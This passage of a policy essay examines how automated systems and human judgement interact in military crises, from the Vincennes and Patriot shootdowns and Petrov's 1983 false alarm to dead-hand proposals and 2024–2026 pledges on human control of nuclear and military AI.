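The altitude error is harder to explain. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, examines whether someone confused the track numbers that computers had assigned to Flight 655 and another aircraft. Anyone who asked about the wrong number would have received accurate data about a different plane. If that happened, the error was due partly to how the system numbered aircraft and partly to the people who used it. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), put more weight on stress and on people unconsciously distorting data to fit the attack they expected.

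Seven minutes was long enough to interpret the information correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that at least one other American ship nearby did so with the same information. The case is therefore a fair argument for more automation, since a simple program comparing successive altitude readings would have reported a climb.

The mistake also had effects well above the tactical level. The United States apologised and offered compensation, while Iran accused it of shooting the plane down deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq. Some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that Washington was about to join the war against them, though Iraqi victories that year had already given them strong reasons to stop. The mistaken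 transponder code may therefore have influenced the end of the war, but Iran's leaders still made the decision and had days to consider it.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies an object and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. A 2017 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes Patriot as one of the first American tactical systems able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

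Automatic mode is a form of pre-delegation, with limits on which kinds of object the system may attack and at what alert level. Commanders accept it because they have so little time. A lecture on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of six or seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three or four for another. A crew has to detect, classify and intercept the missile within that time.

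During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Another Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Two of the eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were attacks on friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

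Energy Daily summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The battery should still have detected a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes it needed. The software then classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were generic and did not reflect that no Iraqi aircraft were flying to launch such a missile.

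People had therefore made the important judgements before the Tornado appeared. The MIT lecture suggests why they leaned towards firing: failing to fire at a missile could cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. The rule for Rostova's drone swarm can be rearranged to say that a crew should fire when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*V* + *C*).

If a missile would kill 1,000 people (*V*) and firing by mistake would kill 10 (*C*), the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being a real missile. That threshold makes sense if the missile might carry a chemical warhead. But an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the people near the radar. If it would kill five soldiers and a mistake would kill two airmen, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. With no Iraqi aircraft in the air, the actual probability that the target was an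 anti-radiation missile was close to zero.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, investigated Patriot's performance and found, according to MIT Technology Review, that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the system. It also found that there were too many batteries, 40 American and 22 from other countries, because intelligence had overestimated Iraq's forces. An excess of batteries makes mistakes more likely even if each battery is accurate. Suppose friendly aircraft pass in front of the radars 20,000 times and the software misclassifies one in 10,000. It will produce two false threats, a large share of the targets when the enemy launches only nine missiles.

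CNAS attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. Better software might have corrected the *Vincennes* crew's mistake, and the Tornado might have been saved in 2003 if the Patriot crew had questioned its software. Errors can therefore happen with or without a person in charge. The Patriot errors had much smaller political consequences than the loss of Flight 655, because Britain stayed in the coalition and kept its aims. A tactical mistake's effect on strategy depends largely on how governments interpret it.

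### Thirty minutes, and how little of them a president gets

Leaders warned of a nuclear attack face similar time pressure, and their decision is plainly strategic. The United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after Russia has launched but before the Russian warheads destroy them. Documents from the National Security Archive (2019) show how this option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. One of them, a 1975 RAND report, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

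Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, published a timeline in which an American infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust one minute after launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, another disarmament group, says the whole flight takes about thirty minutes. The table combines these figures with the warning time the early radars gave.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Basis |
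|---|---|---|
| 0 | Russian missiles take off | |
| 1 | A satellite detects them and alerts warning centres | Global Zero |
| About 15 | Radars of the early type confirm the attack | Fifteen minutes' notice (National Security Archive) |
| About 23 | Last moment for a president to order a launch | Seven minutes to reach high altitude (National Security Archive) |
| About 30 | Warheads arrive | Nuclear Threat Initiative |

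On these figures, everyone involved has about 22 minutes between the first detection and the last useful order. The staff must use part of that time to check for a false alarm, reach the president and explain the options:

president's time = flight time − detection − checking and briefing − launch and escape.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts estimate a president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says two or three minutes at best. If the other figures stay the same, the first estimate leaves about 12 minutes for checking and briefing, and the second about 19 or 20.

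The deadline depends on policy as well as missile flight time. A president has to decide by minute 23 only if he wants to launch the land-based missiles before they can be destroyed. He could instead wait until warheads had landed, or failed to, and retaliate with missiles from submarines at sea. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts outside government question the prompt-launch option because the time pressure could lead to an accidental nuclear war. The argument for keeping the option is that an enemy who expects to destroy the missiles in their silos may be more tempted to attack.

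### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on night duty at a site outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real. He correctly judged it false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought an American first strike would involve a barrage of missiles, because five could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also doubted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, since the radars would have detected real missiles only some minutes later.

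Petrov was well placed to doubt the warning system. Russia Matters describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning its software. Few officers on night duty would have known its faults as well, so his case is better evidence for putting an expert at the screen than just anyone.

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was sensible, but it could have been wrong in a different kind of attack. An attack on national leaders, the most worrying threat according to an Institute for Defense Analyses study of nuclear decision time, might need only a few missiles. An officer who followed Petrov's example too closely could dismiss it as a false alarm.

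Petrov also could not launch anything, since his job was to report up the chain of command. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* gives two views of what might have happened if he had reported differently. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy, thought that Soviet leaders, with a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, argues that there were at least three more layers of assessment and decision above Petrov. Neither view can be tested, but Podvig's account makes it hard to claim that Petrov alone prevented a war.

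*Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), also by Podvig, describes how a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show incoming missiles in June 1980. Officers found that the sensors had detected nothing. Podvig doubts that it matters much whether AI does some of the processing in such a system. He thinks it is more useful to study how people, organisations and information interact.

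No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, so people got it right in every case on record. That record is consistent with excellent human judgement, but also with a good deal of luck. If people had correctly dismissed ten serious false alarms out of ten, the true chance of failure on each could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

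In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, to make sure that its forces could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers have described the system as working in four steps.

1. In a crisis, the high command switches it on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checks whether it can still communicate with the high command.
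3. If there have been explosions and the high command is silent, authority passes to a small group of officers in a deep bunker.
4. They can launch special rockets that fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the missiles that survive.

By this account, Perimeter delegates launch authority to people in advance, but machines control when they receive it. It also responds to explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a launch detected by satellite. A leader who trusted it could wait when a warning came in, because his death would not prevent retaliation. Perimeter may therefore have given Soviet leaders more time to think, although the officers in the bunker would have faced a terrible choice with very little information.

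In 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed something similar for the United States. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* argues that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI are giving American leaders less time to respond, and that the existing command network may be too slow for a president to make a considered decision and send out the orders. Their system would use AI to detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance.

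Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes this as giving AI control of the launch button. That description leaves out the political decision in the plan, since a president would choose the responses beforehand. An enemy who knew about the system would also have less reason to hope that killing the president would prevent retaliation. But a rogue commander might have ordered the enemy's launch, or the Kremlin might call to say it was an accident. A president could take such a call into account, but the system would do so only if somebody had anticipated it.

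Unlike Perimeter, a system that has to act before the incoming warheads land must rely on warning alone, so any false alarm could trigger it. If a real attack came once in a thousand years and a convincing false alarm once in ten, only about one alarm in 101 would be real. Software that halved the number of false alarms would raise this to about one in 51. Engineers also could not train the software on real attacks, because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened.

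O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The United States already has submarines that can retaliate after an attack, which is the simplest reason to agree. If the worry is that nobody will be left to give them the order, a president can delegate authority to surviving officers, so that a human still makes the decision.

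### Could faster analysis give leaders more time?

The same timeline supports a more hopeful argument, that AI could add time for human judgement by speeding up the work that comes before it. If software cut the 12 minutes of checking and briefing to six, a president with 10 minutes to decide would have 16. On the Nuclear Threat Initiative's more pessimistic estimate, halving the staff's time would give the president about 12 minutes instead of two or three.

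The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* argues similarly for networks that let widely separated headquarters see warning data at the same time. The Institute for Defense Analyses suggests new sensors or better use of data from existing ones. It also suggests detecting signs of an attack before launch, so that leaders can start discussing their options earlier.

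Faster software cannot make radar detect missiles before they come into view. If radar confirms an attack at minute 15 and the last useful order is at minute 23, a president who waits for confirmation has at most eight minutes left to decide. Newer sensors may confirm an attack earlier, which would help more than faster processing.

Detecting preparations for an attack hours or days ahead could save much more time than speeding up decisions in the last half hour, and it suits software that can search large amounts of data. But a prediction that the enemy is about to attack could be dangerous. A government that put its forces on alert in response might look as if it were preparing to strike first, and the enemy's software could detect the alert too.

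Earlier warnings may also be less reliable. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026) finds that, under its missile warning rules for regional threats, US Strategic Command accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert forces. That may be a good trade-off for soldiers who need to reach a shelter, since a false alarm does them little harm, but it would be a bad one for a president deciding whether to launch.

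Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports the opposite worry from a forum in New York, that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. Automated cyber defence is one way this could happen. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* explains that one country's system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack on its nuclear command network. Both governments would then have minutes to decide what had happened.

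Both arguments are sound, because AI can shorten the staff work and also cause emergencies that begin with less warning. The president will get the saved minutes only if procedures reserve them for him, and even then he may have only the software's conclusion to read. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people resist bad advice best when they can check the evidence themselves, so it would help to use some of those minutes to show him what each sensor detected.

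### Promises of human control

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should maintain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. It rules out a machine that launches on its own authority, but it does not cover the warnings and recommendations that reach a leader beforehand. A president who had three minutes to decide and approved the only option an AI system presented would still be complying with the agreement.

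An older American policy had broader wording. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" covers AI advice, though the human in the loop might only pass on the software's assessment.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the United Nations, it demands that "human control and oversight" be kept over these systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted against it (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear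 Nexus*, 2026).

The United States and Russia both voted against the nuclear resolution. The clearest American explanation in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the US delegation said risked a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". China did not vote against the nuclear draft in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. A government may oppose the nuclear resolution only because it objects to other countries setting rules for its arsenal, so a vote against it does not show that the government wants machines to launch its missiles.

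The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

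The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had separately agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but less certain. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Nobody has defined a "major" action or said what a person has to do to be "involved".

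On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their statement mentions the risks of AI in early-warning systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026), so it comes closer to addressing the problem of AI advising human decision-makers. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

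| Commitment | Who supports it | What it covers | Does it reach AI advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States and China | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Command, control and communications systems | Partly, through "oversight" |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Military decisions, especially "major" actions | Unclear |
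| Ban treaty parties, December 2026 | 75 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in early warning | Identifies the risk but sets no detailed rule |

Some experts are trying to make these promises more precise. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese specialist each propose limits on military AI. BOL News reports that the Chinese specialist, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wants both governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could claim to have it while allowing very different amounts of automation. He also proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI. Neither government has formally adopted the recommendations.

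A rule that covered AI advice could require a second kind of sensor to confirm any attack that software reports, and require staff to show leaders the evidence and the options the software had ranked lower. Neither country could easily verify compliance by inspecting the other's warning software. But they could describe their procedures to each other and practise them in joint exercises, and each would have good reason to want the other's warnings to be accurate.
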